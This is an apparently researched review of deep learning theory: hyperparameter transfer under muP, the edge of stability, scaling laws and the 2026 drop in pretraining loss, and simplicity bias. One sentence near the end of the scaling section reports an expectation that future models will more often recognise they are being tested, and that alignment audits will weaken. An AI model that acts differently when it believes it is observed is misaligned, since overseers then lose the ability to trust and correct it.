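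One cause is the batch size. An update averages the gradients from B tokens. A token's own gradient lines up perfectly with its input, while another token's gradient overlaps with it only by chance, by about 1/√n. There are B such overlaps with random signs, so together they come to about √(B/n) times the token's own contribution. With the roughly one million tokens per batch in these experiments and a width of 2,048, that is a factor of 23. muP's theory keeps B fixed and sends n to infinity, which makes the factor zero. So the problem is again the order of limits, as in the last section. (The estimate treats gradients from different tokens as unrelated. Early in training they are strongly related, which helps explain why muP's assumption holds at first.)

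Weight decay corrects the mistake. At each step, it shrinks every weight by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where λ sets its strength. Under Adam, the weights eventually settle at a size where shrinkage balances growth, and each step then changes them by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ). If muP divides η by 16 and λ stays the same, relative changes in the wide network are 4 times too small. If developers also multiply λ by 16, the product ηλ stays the same, and so do the relative changes. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well to a billion-parameter model only when λ was increased in this way.

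For most of training, then, weight decay cancels muP's scaling. muP's remaining effect is to make steps smaller at the start, much like the "warmup" that developers already use. Kosson and colleagues got most of muP's benefit without it by raising the learning rate exponentially from a low value, although muP was slightly more stable at high learning rates. An ordinary linear warmup didn't provide enough of that benefit, even when it took up half of training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites several groups that found muP helps mainly early in training unless developers adjust weight decay.

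*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) also finds that muP works although its assumptions fail, but gives a different reason. Its 16 ablations (experiments that each change part of the recipe) identify the embedding layer's learning rate as the key factor. This rate is much higher under muP than under the standard setup, and training becomes unstable if it is too low. That fits the table above, where a single lower learning rate for the whole network nearly stopped the input weights from learning. Both explanations may be right, since one concerns how the embeddings compare with other layers and the other concerns how step sizes change over time.

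### How much credit does the theory deserve?

Even if muP's assumptions held throughout training, the infinite-width limit wouldn't guarantee transfer at practical widths, because it determines where the best learning rate ends up as width grows but not how quickly it gets there. For the recipe to be useful, the best learning rate must have nearly settled at width 256 while the loss is still far from its limit. If the loss had nearly settled too, the large model would be little better than the small one. Yang and colleagues called this a "theoretical puzzle". Part of the answer is that the loss is fairly flat around the best learning rate, so a small error raises it only slightly. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and roughly determine the best settings. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM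 Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof of transfer across widths came only in 2026, and it covers linear networks.

Sceptics object that developers could have found muP by experiment or derived it from a simple model. The second point is partly right, since the calculation at the start of this section used one hidden layer, no nonlinearity and no infinite limit. Parts of the full muP recipe may also be unnecessary. Kosson and colleagues cite 2024 results in which standard initialization with a separate learning rate for each layer transferred as well as muP or better.

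This weakens the case for infinite-width theory more than the case for toy models. If a two-layer linear network gives a useful rule for a transformer with billions of parameters, a toy-model result has transferred. Finding the rule by trial and error would also have been harder than it sounds, because several settings have to change together and copying them all unchanged fails. muP is still the clearest example so far of a number carrying over, although the number comes from tuning a small real network and theory supplies only the rule for rescaling it. The mechanism the theory proposed carries over only to the beginning of training.

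### The edge of stability

A second body of theory asks how high the learning rate can go before training breaks down. The answer depends on the curvature of the loss. Sharpness, S, is the curvature in the steepest direction, or formally the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). On the simple loss ½Sx², gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηS)·x(t).

If S is greater than 2/η, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At S = 190, x shrinks by 10% per step. At S = 210, it grows by 10% per step, so after 50 steps it is over 100 times larger.

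The linear network's problem with width is an example of this. Near a solution, its sharpness is about n + 1 at width n, so the highest stable learning rate is about 0.008 at width 256 and 0.0005 at width 4,096. Under muP, sharpness stays nearly the same across widths in real networks too, according to work by Noci and colleagues cited in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*.

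Classical theory recommends a learning rate η safely below 2/S, where S is the sharpness. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when neural networks were trained on the whole dataset at every step (full-batch training), sharpness rose to about 2/η, the limit of this safe region, and hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling in the long run. They called this the edge of stability.

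Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why training doesn't diverge. Suppose the weights bounce back and forth around an average position w, at a distance x along the sharpest direction u. The gradient is then approximately

∇L(w) + xS·u + ½x²∇S(w).

The middle term causes the bouncing and averages to zero because x keeps changing sign, but the last term doesn't average to zero because x² is always positive. Following the last term downhill reduces the sharpness. So when sharpness passes 2/η, the bouncing grows, and the larger bounces push the sharpness back down.

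The exact path is often chaotic, so Cohen and colleagues calculate its average instead, which they call the central flow:

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where σ² is the average of x². They find σ² by requiring sharpness to stay at 2/η, so they don't have to fit it to data. With one unstable direction, it is 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩/‖∇S‖². In their experiments, this correctly predicted the size of the bounces. The full theory, which allows many unstable directions, also predicted the smoothed loss curves of gradient descent and of RMSProp (Adam without momentum) on several architectures.

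These predictions are unusually accurate for nonlinear networks, but the networks were small and the training was full-batch. Language models are trained on a different random batch at each step, and no one has derived a central flow for that case. The theory also assumes that sharpness rises, without explaining why. The two-weight network from the first section gives a small example of why it might. If both weights start equal and close to zero, sharpness falls from s to s/2 and then rises to 2s as the network learns. Theorists have proved that sharpness rises in deep linear networks, but Simon and colleagues say that a quantitative explanation for realistic networks is still missing.

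### Measuring sharpness in language models

Calculating sharpness exactly takes too much computation for models with billions of parameters, so researchers use substitutes. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates it by perturbing the weights, and checks the estimate against the true value on a model with only 14 million parameters. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest learning rate η_c at which the next update would increase the loss. They define critical sharpness as 2/η_c, and can usually measure it by evaluating the loss five or six times.

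Kalra and colleagues applied this to saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Critical sharpness fell quickly early on and then rose for the rest of training. The edge of stability would produce such a rise, because the learning rate η was falling, which raised the threshold 2/η. But sharpness could also rise without reaching the threshold, and they didn't compare the two at this size. They did compare them in separate GPT-style training runs, where sharpness stayed at the threshold while the learning rate was constant. With Adam, momentum multiplies the threshold by 19 at a common setting, giving about 38/η, and the relevant sharpness accounts for Adam's separate step size for each parameter.

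Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*. They trained language models of 43 to 787 million parameters in more than 100 runs and examined over 3,000 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at various learning rates. They classed the model as being at the edge of stability if the simulation was stable at the learning rate used in training but diverged at a slightly higher one.

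Many checkpoints, but not all, were at the edge of stability. Models left it when the learning rate fell far enough, and with small batches they were mostly stable after the early phase. Some runs with very high learning rates went well past the edge. At a peak rate of 0.04, the simulation was stable only up to about a tenth of the actual learning rate, and the final loss was worse. The edge of stability is therefore common in language model pretraining, but theories that assume a model is there won't always apply, especially near the end of a run, when developers usually lower the learning rate.

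Cai and colleagues also found that the loss always curved slightly downward in some directions. After warmup, this negative curvature was less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. But on a quadratic loss, any negative curvature makes the weights diverge at every learning rate, so the researchers had to cancel it before they could test for the edge of stability. The quadratic approximation behind the 2/η rule therefore fails for language models in a second way, which the original full-batch work didn't address.

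What happens at the 2/η threshold also depends on the optimizer. In plain gradient descent on a one-dimensional quadratic, when ηS = 2, each step exactly reverses the previous one and leaves the loss unchanged. Above that value, the oscillations grow. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, studied a version of Muon without momentum in language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters. A form of sharpness adapted to Muon still levelled off near 2/η, but the other behaviours no longer coincided with that threshold. Steps could leave the loss roughly unchanged while successive updates were far from reversing each other. In the 22- and 130-million-parameter models, raising the learning rate partway through training could initially increase the loss but still lead to a lower final loss.

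At least the rise in sharpness has thus carried over to a 7-billion-parameter model. Each optimizer needs its own formula for the exact threshold, and tests of whether sharpness sits at that threshold in real training have only covered models of up to about a billion parameters.

Measurements of this kind can be useful even where the theory is incomplete. Kalra and colleagues measured how far OLMo-2 7B could move along a fine-tuning update before its loss on pretraining text began to rise. They varied the share of pretraining text mixed in with the mathematics data and estimated that a share of about 70% would allow the largest safe steps. When they trained the model, about 60% gave the best balance between learning mathematics and keeping general knowledge. Mathematics scores alone were usually highest with little pretraining text and a high learning rate, but the model then lost some general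 knowledge.

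## Can theory predict how loss falls with scale?

Before an expensive pretraining run, developers train a series of smaller models, fit a curve called a scaling law to their losses, and extend it to the amount of computation they plan to use. Scaling laws can forecast very well, but forecasting with a fitted formula doesn't count as transfer in the sense of the first section. Theorists want to explain the curve's shape and calculate its steepness before anyone trains a model.

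### The fitted law

The usual formula is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training (the "compute"), A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as C grows. E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because even a perfect predictor can't know for certain which word a writer will choose next.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and found α ≈ 0.05. With that exponent, using ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

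In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated the effects of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94. Ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as many of each, and the loss falls to 1.86. This drop is less than 4% of the total loss but 29% of the part above the 1.69 floor. The exponent relating loss to compute is therefore 0.15 if we subtract the floor first and below 0.02 if we don't. Nobody knows the true floor, which makes it harder to check a theoretical exponent against a measured one.

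Forecasts work best when developers train the small models and the large one with the same methods. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code using models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

### Three toy explanations

An input may consist of thousands of numbers but vary in far fewer independent ways. Theorists call the number of independent ways the dimension of the data manifold, d. If a network with N parameters divides the manifold into about N patches, each about N^(−1/d) wide, and fits a flat piece to each, the error within a patch grows as the square of its width. The loss grows as the square of the error, so it falls as N^(−4/d). In two dimensions, ten times as many parameters would divide the loss by 100. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, which corresponds to about 53 dimensions. With that exponent,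 ten times as many parameters would cut the loss by only 16%.

Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed this account in 2020. They confirmed it on toy tasks where they could vary d using a random "teacher" network, then tried it on GPT-type language models, where they had to estimate d from the activity inside trained models. The second test is much weaker, because such estimates are unreliable in high dimensions and measuring a model after training doesn't forecast how it will train. The formula also gives only a lower bound on the exponent, because a network can do better than an approximation made of flat pieces if the function it has to learn is simple enough.

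Michaud, Liu and colleagues assume in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that predicting text requires many separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list. The k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and models learn the most common skills first. A model that has learned n skills still incurs loss on all the rarer ones, and adding up their frequencies gives a loss proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with the total number of parameters N as N^(−α).

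Data works a little differently. A model needs to see enough examples of a skill to learn it, so the rarest skill it can learn has a rank n proportional to D^(1/(1+α)). The loss then falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), which means that the exponent for data should always be smaller than the one for parameters. Published fits don't settle whether it is:

| Fit | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data, predicted from it | Exponent for data, fitted |
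|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Refit of Hoffmann's data, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on networks trained on many small logic puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but their average loss fell smoothly. For language models, they grouped predictions that would push the weights in similar directions and treated each group as a skill. The groups' frequencies fell with rank at an exponent of roughly −1.2, whereas the measured scaling law implied −1.08. The loss exponent depends only on the part beyond −1, so the skills would imply an exponent of about 0.2, while the models showed 0.08. Michaud and colleagues call their finding tentative.

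*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) treats the skills account as a limiting case of a broader model. In other regimes of that model, the loss depends on how finely a network can approximate the data distribution, much as in the manifold account. The paper also suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel, rather than strictly one after another.

A network can represent a feature of the text as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer that is m numbers wide has only m perpendicular directions, but text has many more features than that. A model can fit in extra features by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other because their directions overlap. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. At Kimi K3's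 width of 7,168, the average is about 0.00014.

Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that interference between features in superposition accounts for much of the fall in loss with model size. They varied the amount of superposition in a toy model. When there was little, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, but when there was a lot, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of data, where m is the model's dimension.

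This predicts an exponent of 1 for width, and open language models come fairly close at about 0.9. Hoffmann's formula gives a similar value. Its exponent for parameters is 0.34, and parameters grow roughly as the 2.5th power of width because developers usually make models deeper as they widen them, so the exponent for width is about 0.34 × 2.5 = 0.85. This is the closest match of the three, but width is hard to isolate in published models because wider ones are also deeper and often train on more data. The comparison also requires an estimate of the loss floor.

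A power law alone is weak evidence for any of these accounts, since all three lead to one from different assumptions. A match between the predicted and measured exponents is better evidence, provided the theorist can calculate the prediction without looking at the loss curve.

### An exponent from the statistics of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use theory to predict how loss falls with scale when data is the bottleneck. They say no earlier theory could predict the scaling exponent for any modern language model on any natural-language dataset. Their formula uses two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer.

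A rough version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). In a dataset of D tokens, chance produces correlations of about 1/√D, so a model can learn from real ones only up to the distance where n^(−β) = 1/√D, or n = D^(1/(2β)). Suppose also that a context of n tokens brings the best achievable loss to within about n^(−γ) of the floor. Substituting the first result into the second gives

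L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

With illustrative values of β = 1 and γ = 0.3, a hundred times more data lets the model use ten times as much context and halves the loss above the floor.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2- and LLaMA-style models from scratch on simple AI-written children's stories (TinyStories) and on Wikipedia articles (WikiText). They report a "remarkable match" between predicted and measured exponents, with no free parameters to adjust.

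In the first section's terms, a number has transferred from theory to real transformers trained on real text, which did not happen with any of the three toy explanations. But the datasets are tiny by current standards. The larger standard version of WikiText has about 100 million tokens, and Kimi K2's pretraining used 150,000 times as many. The theory also predicts only the slope of the curve, so a developer would still have to fit its height and floor to forecast a loss.

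### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki that gives the pretraining loss of each base model since GPT-3.5. The essay reports log-perplexity, or average loss per token, on code that OpenAI keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model with which OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76.

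For the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary from Techkoll, gives METR's range as four to ten.

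Under a fixed scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly drops get smaller. To make the loss fall seven times faster without changing anything else, a developer would have to raise the growth factor to at least the seventh power. For example, compute that used to grow fourfold a year would have to grow more than 16,000-fold a year.

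The break looks sharper because the slow period before it was also unusual. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied its accumulated research and spare compute all at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the break mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

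Anthropic's data fit this reading. In December, its chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so their loss values aren't directly comparable. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a further large drop for a model that Anthropic had in November but hasn't released. It also reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less. If so, better methods probably account for much of Anthropic's progress.

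Part of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and an equally good model gets a higher loss per token. That could hide some progress after GPT-4, but the switch happened in 2024, so it doesn't explain a break in 2026. Another objection is that newer models train on more code and so do better on a test made of code. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which uses the same tokenizer, scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. At least one other developer has therefore reached a loss well below GPT-4's on this test.

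### Why a law may not survive a new recipe

A scaling law describes one recipe, meaning a particular architecture, optimizer, data mixture and training schedule. A better recipe can lower the constant A, which shifts the whole curve down, or raise α, which makes the curve steeper. The Muon optimizer reportedly saves about half the pretraining compute. If that saving holds at every scale, Muon lowers A and leaves α unchanged. With α = 0.05 and no irreducible loss, the loss would then be 3% lower at any level of compute, and a tenfold increase in compute would still reduce it by 11%.

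Several such shifts in quick succession would look like an acceleration on a chart of loss against time, even if no exponent had changed. In the manifold and skills accounts, as in Cagnetta and colleagues' formula, the exponent comes from the data. If these theories are right, a new optimizer should mostly shift the curve, and only a change in the data should make it steeper. OpenAI's figures can't be used to test this because they show loss by date, not by compute.

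The 2020 law fitted its data well but misled developers. It implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose law also fitted its data well, concluded that both should grow about 3.2 times. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, then outperformed DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used about the same compute. Later analyses traced much of the disagreement to details such as the length of the learning-rate warmup and which parameters to count.

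### From loss to abilities

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but the models people use have also been through RL. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), another Chinese news report, gives figures from Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

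| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. These differences matter for policy because Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

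In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Vladimir Ivanov measured the same effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the yearly gain of 13.3 points among the best open models. The estimate of that share is very uncertain (35% to 75%), and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed frontier models. The result was about the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or other data, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's test consists of code.

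Loss can also improve faster than measured abilities. Techkoll reports that METR researchers found no break in two capability indices corresponding to the break in OpenAI's loss. Base-model loss doesn't capture how well a model uses additional output tokens, for instance in long chains of reasoning, and the researchers suggest that models also differ in this skill.

Even for base models, forecasting the loss isn't enough to predict which abilities will appear. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would come at which loss. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. It is also hard to judge how large a given drop in loss is, because the floor is unknown. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the remaining avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but only 13% if it is 0.3. In principle, researchers could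 use the skills account to predict which abilities come next, but they would first have to list a model's skills and rank them by how often text requires them.

Pachocki also expects that as loss falls, today's methods of auditing alignment will work less well and models will more often recognise that they are being tested. He bases this on the recent trend. Neither the fitted scaling laws nor the toy explanations imply it.

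## Do large models prefer simple solutions, as small ones do?

Many settings of a network's weights can give the same training loss but behave differently on new inputs. A network's inductive bias is whatever makes training end at one of these settings rather than another. Theorists have found that small networks are biased toward simple solutions, and people who speculate about the goals of future models often assume that large networks are too.

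Researchers use the name "simplicity bias" for at least three results. Networks trained by gradient descent learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Simple functions fill more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones do. In singular learning theory, Bayesian learning favours solutions that leave many weights free to vary. "Simple" means something different in each case, and nobody has established a general measure of simplicity.

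### Strong patterns come first

Saxe and colleagues' 2014 result, mentioned in the first section, is that a deep linear network learns the strongest components of its task first. To see why, take a network with two layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x, and train it with squared error on inputs that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Let Σ be the matrix of correlations between the inputs and the correct outputs. With very small steps, the weights follow

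dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁) and dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

A singular value decomposition splits Σ into components, each of which links one direction in the input to one direction in the output with a strength s. If the starting weights line up with these directions, they stay lined up, and each component gets its own pair of equations:

dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂) and dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the component's weights in the two layers. If they start equal, their product a follows the equation from the first section, da/dt = 2a(s − a), whose solution is

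a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

which reaches half its final height at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). With a₀ = 0.001, a component of strength 4 gets there at t ≈ 1.04 and a component of strength 1 at t ≈ 3.45. By the time the stronger one is 99% complete, the weaker one has reached only about 2% of its final size. For a while, the network therefore computes almost exactly a one-component function. "Simple" here means built from few components.

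The ordering comes from depth. In a one-layer network, da/dt = s − a, and every component is half complete at t ≈ 0.69 whatever its strength. With two layers, each layer's weight grows in proportion to the other's, so a component that starts small stays small for a long time. The ordering also requires small starting weights, because otherwise there is little delay.

Networks with frozen features have a similar property, called spectral bias. They learn patterns with large eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel fastest. In common networks these patterns change slowly as the input changes, so the networks learn broad trends before fine detail. If the eigenvalue falls as 1/k² for a wave with k cycles, a wave with ten cycles takes 100 times as long to learn as a wave with one. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that patterns with large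 eigenvalues also generalize better.

### What language models learn first

Text has no obvious equivalent of a slow wave, because tokens are separate symbols rather than points on a line. The closest equivalent may be a statistic involving only a few tokens. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe studies in which small transformers first learned which token tends to follow which, then the statistics of longer sequences, and only later how to continue a repeated passage or match nested brackets.

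Learning short-range statistics first looks like simplicity bias, but models may do so because these statistics are useful more often. For example, knowing which token usually follows "of" helps far more often than knowing a rule for nested brackets. The skills account of scaling laws predicts such an order from frequency alone.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different models learn skills in the same order. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. A model counted as having learned a task at the first checkpoint where its accuracy passed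 80%.

The models learned the tasks in a similar order, even though they came from four families trained on different data. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task came no earlier than the tasks it combined. It came before all of them in only three cases, compared with roughly 25 expected from a random order.

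The agreement depends on how one defines learning. When the researchers used a threshold relative to each model's best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They argue, plausibly, that a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task. They also grouped the tasks a model never learned at the end of its order, so part of the correlation may reflect only which tasks were too hard for every model.

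Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change during training, without testing the model on that task. They used the learning curves of other tasks whose internal representations in the same model were similar to its own. The predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. The method needs the other tasks' curves from the same training run, so it can't forecast a future run.

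Language models seem to learn many basic skills in a stable order, usually the parts before the whole. The linear theory didn't predict this order, because that would require calculating a strength s for a skill such as capitalizing a word, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Muon can reverse the order

Saxe and colleagues' result is for plain gradient descent, which is too unstable for training large language models. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. Muon makes all components of an update about the same size. In a simplified version without momentum, a component's two weights therefore grow at a constant speed until their product reaches s. The weaker component finishes first because its s is smaller.

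| Time at which a component is half complete | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, gradient descent | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Two layers, gradient descent | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| Two layers, simplified Muon | 1.38 | 0.68 |

(Only comparisons within a row mean anything, since the optimizers measure time in different units.)

Dragutinović and colleagues then looked for tasks where this difference would matter. In one, a linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, and the same simple rule connected them all. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which uses a random batch of examples at each step), the network learned the shared rule and applied it to the other 35. With simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 pairings equally well but did badly on the rest.

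In another task, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The researchers then tested it on steps of −2. When trained with SGD, it did almost as well on these as on steps of 2, which were in its training data, but when trained with full Muon, it did poorly.

These are very small networks on tasks designed to have a hidden common rule, and the researchers say they don't know what happens at larger scale. But their linear calculation alone shows that the order of learning isn't a property of neural networks as such. Adam's steps hardly depend on gradient size either, so the gradient-descent result doesn't automatically apply to it. The ten models that Liu and colleagues studied were all trained with variants of Adam. Repeating that study on models trained with Muon would be informative.

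The order of learning also doesn't determine the final model. The linear network eventually learns both components, whether it is trained with gradient descent or Muon. An early bias affects the final model only if training stops before the slower patterns appear, or if the patterns learned first leave less for later ones to explain.

### How much of weight space a function fills

A different kind of simplicity bias exists before training. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others.

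A single neuron shows how random weights can favor simple functions. Let it output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, where each input is 0 or 1 and each of w₁, w₂ and b is −1, 0 or 1. Of the 27 possible settings, 12 always output 0 and four always output 1. The other 11 each give a different function, such as "x₁ and x₂", but none gives "exactly one of x₁ and x₂". A setting chosen uniformly at random therefore gives a constant function 59% of the time.

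Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) studied this map from parameters to functions in a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. It has 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If random weights produced each function equally often, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. In the experiment, some functions came up again and again. The researchers measured a function's complexity K by how far a compression algorithm could shorten the list of its 128 outputs, and found that its probability obeyed a bound of the form

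P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b),

where a and b are constants. Common functions were therefore simple, although some simple functions were rare too.

A network needs a bias of this sort to generalize. Suppose we train on 64 of the 128 inputs. That leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the data, and for any unseen input half of them output 1. If all were equally likely, the network's predictions would be no better than coin flips. A bias toward simple functions helps if the correct function is simple. The bias also has to be steep, because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard and colleagues (2025) weakened the bias by starting networks from larger random weights, and the trained networks then generalized worse on simple functions.

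Training could in principle override the bias. Mingard and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does in small image and text classifiers. They compared the probability that SGD ends at a particular function with the probability of getting that function by drawing weights at random and keeping only networks that fit the training data. The two were closely correlated over many orders of magnitude, and the choice of optimizer made a smaller difference. For these classifiers, then, the volume of weight space that a function fills is a good guide to whether training will find it.

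There is less evidence that transformers prefer simple solutions. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) gave short binary strings to transformers with random weights. The transformers computed low-sensitivity functions, in which flipping one input bit rarely changes the output, more often than an older type of network did. Trained language models are much harder to study this way, because nobody could sample random weights until they happened to produce one. The 2021 study estimated its probabilities with the infinite-width Gaussian process, which leaves out the feature learning that happens in pretraining.

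Which functions fill the most parameter space also depends on the architecture. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 transformers of 40 to 120 million parameters, replacing the standard nonlinearities with pairs of curves tuned to a particular dataset. Each pair is defined by only 128 numbers. The tuned versions beat the standard transformer on all seven datasets, but curves tuned to mathematics made models worse at natural language. The tuned networks also seemed to have wider regions of low loss. If 128 numbers can change which functions a transformer learns easily, a result about the bias of one architecture may not hold for another.

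### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which describes the volume around a single solution. The nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. Three example losses, each a function of two weights x and y, illustrate this.

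| Loss near the solution | λ | Factor by which the area shrinks when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 100 |
| x² (y is free) | 1/2 | 10 |
| x⁴ (y is free) | 1/4 | 3.2 |

Each direction with ordinary curvature adds 1/2 to λ, and a free direction adds nothing. A network with d weights has λ = d/2 if the data determine all of them, and a smaller λ otherwise. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that "simple" in this theory means a smaller λ, not fewer parameters.

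A Bayesian learner considers all settings of the weights and gives each a probability proportional to e^(−nL), where L is its average loss on n samples, multiplied by a prior probability. To compare two solutions, we add up the probability around each. Only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the solution's own contribute much, and they fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The total is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is called the free energy:

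F ≈ nL + λ log n.

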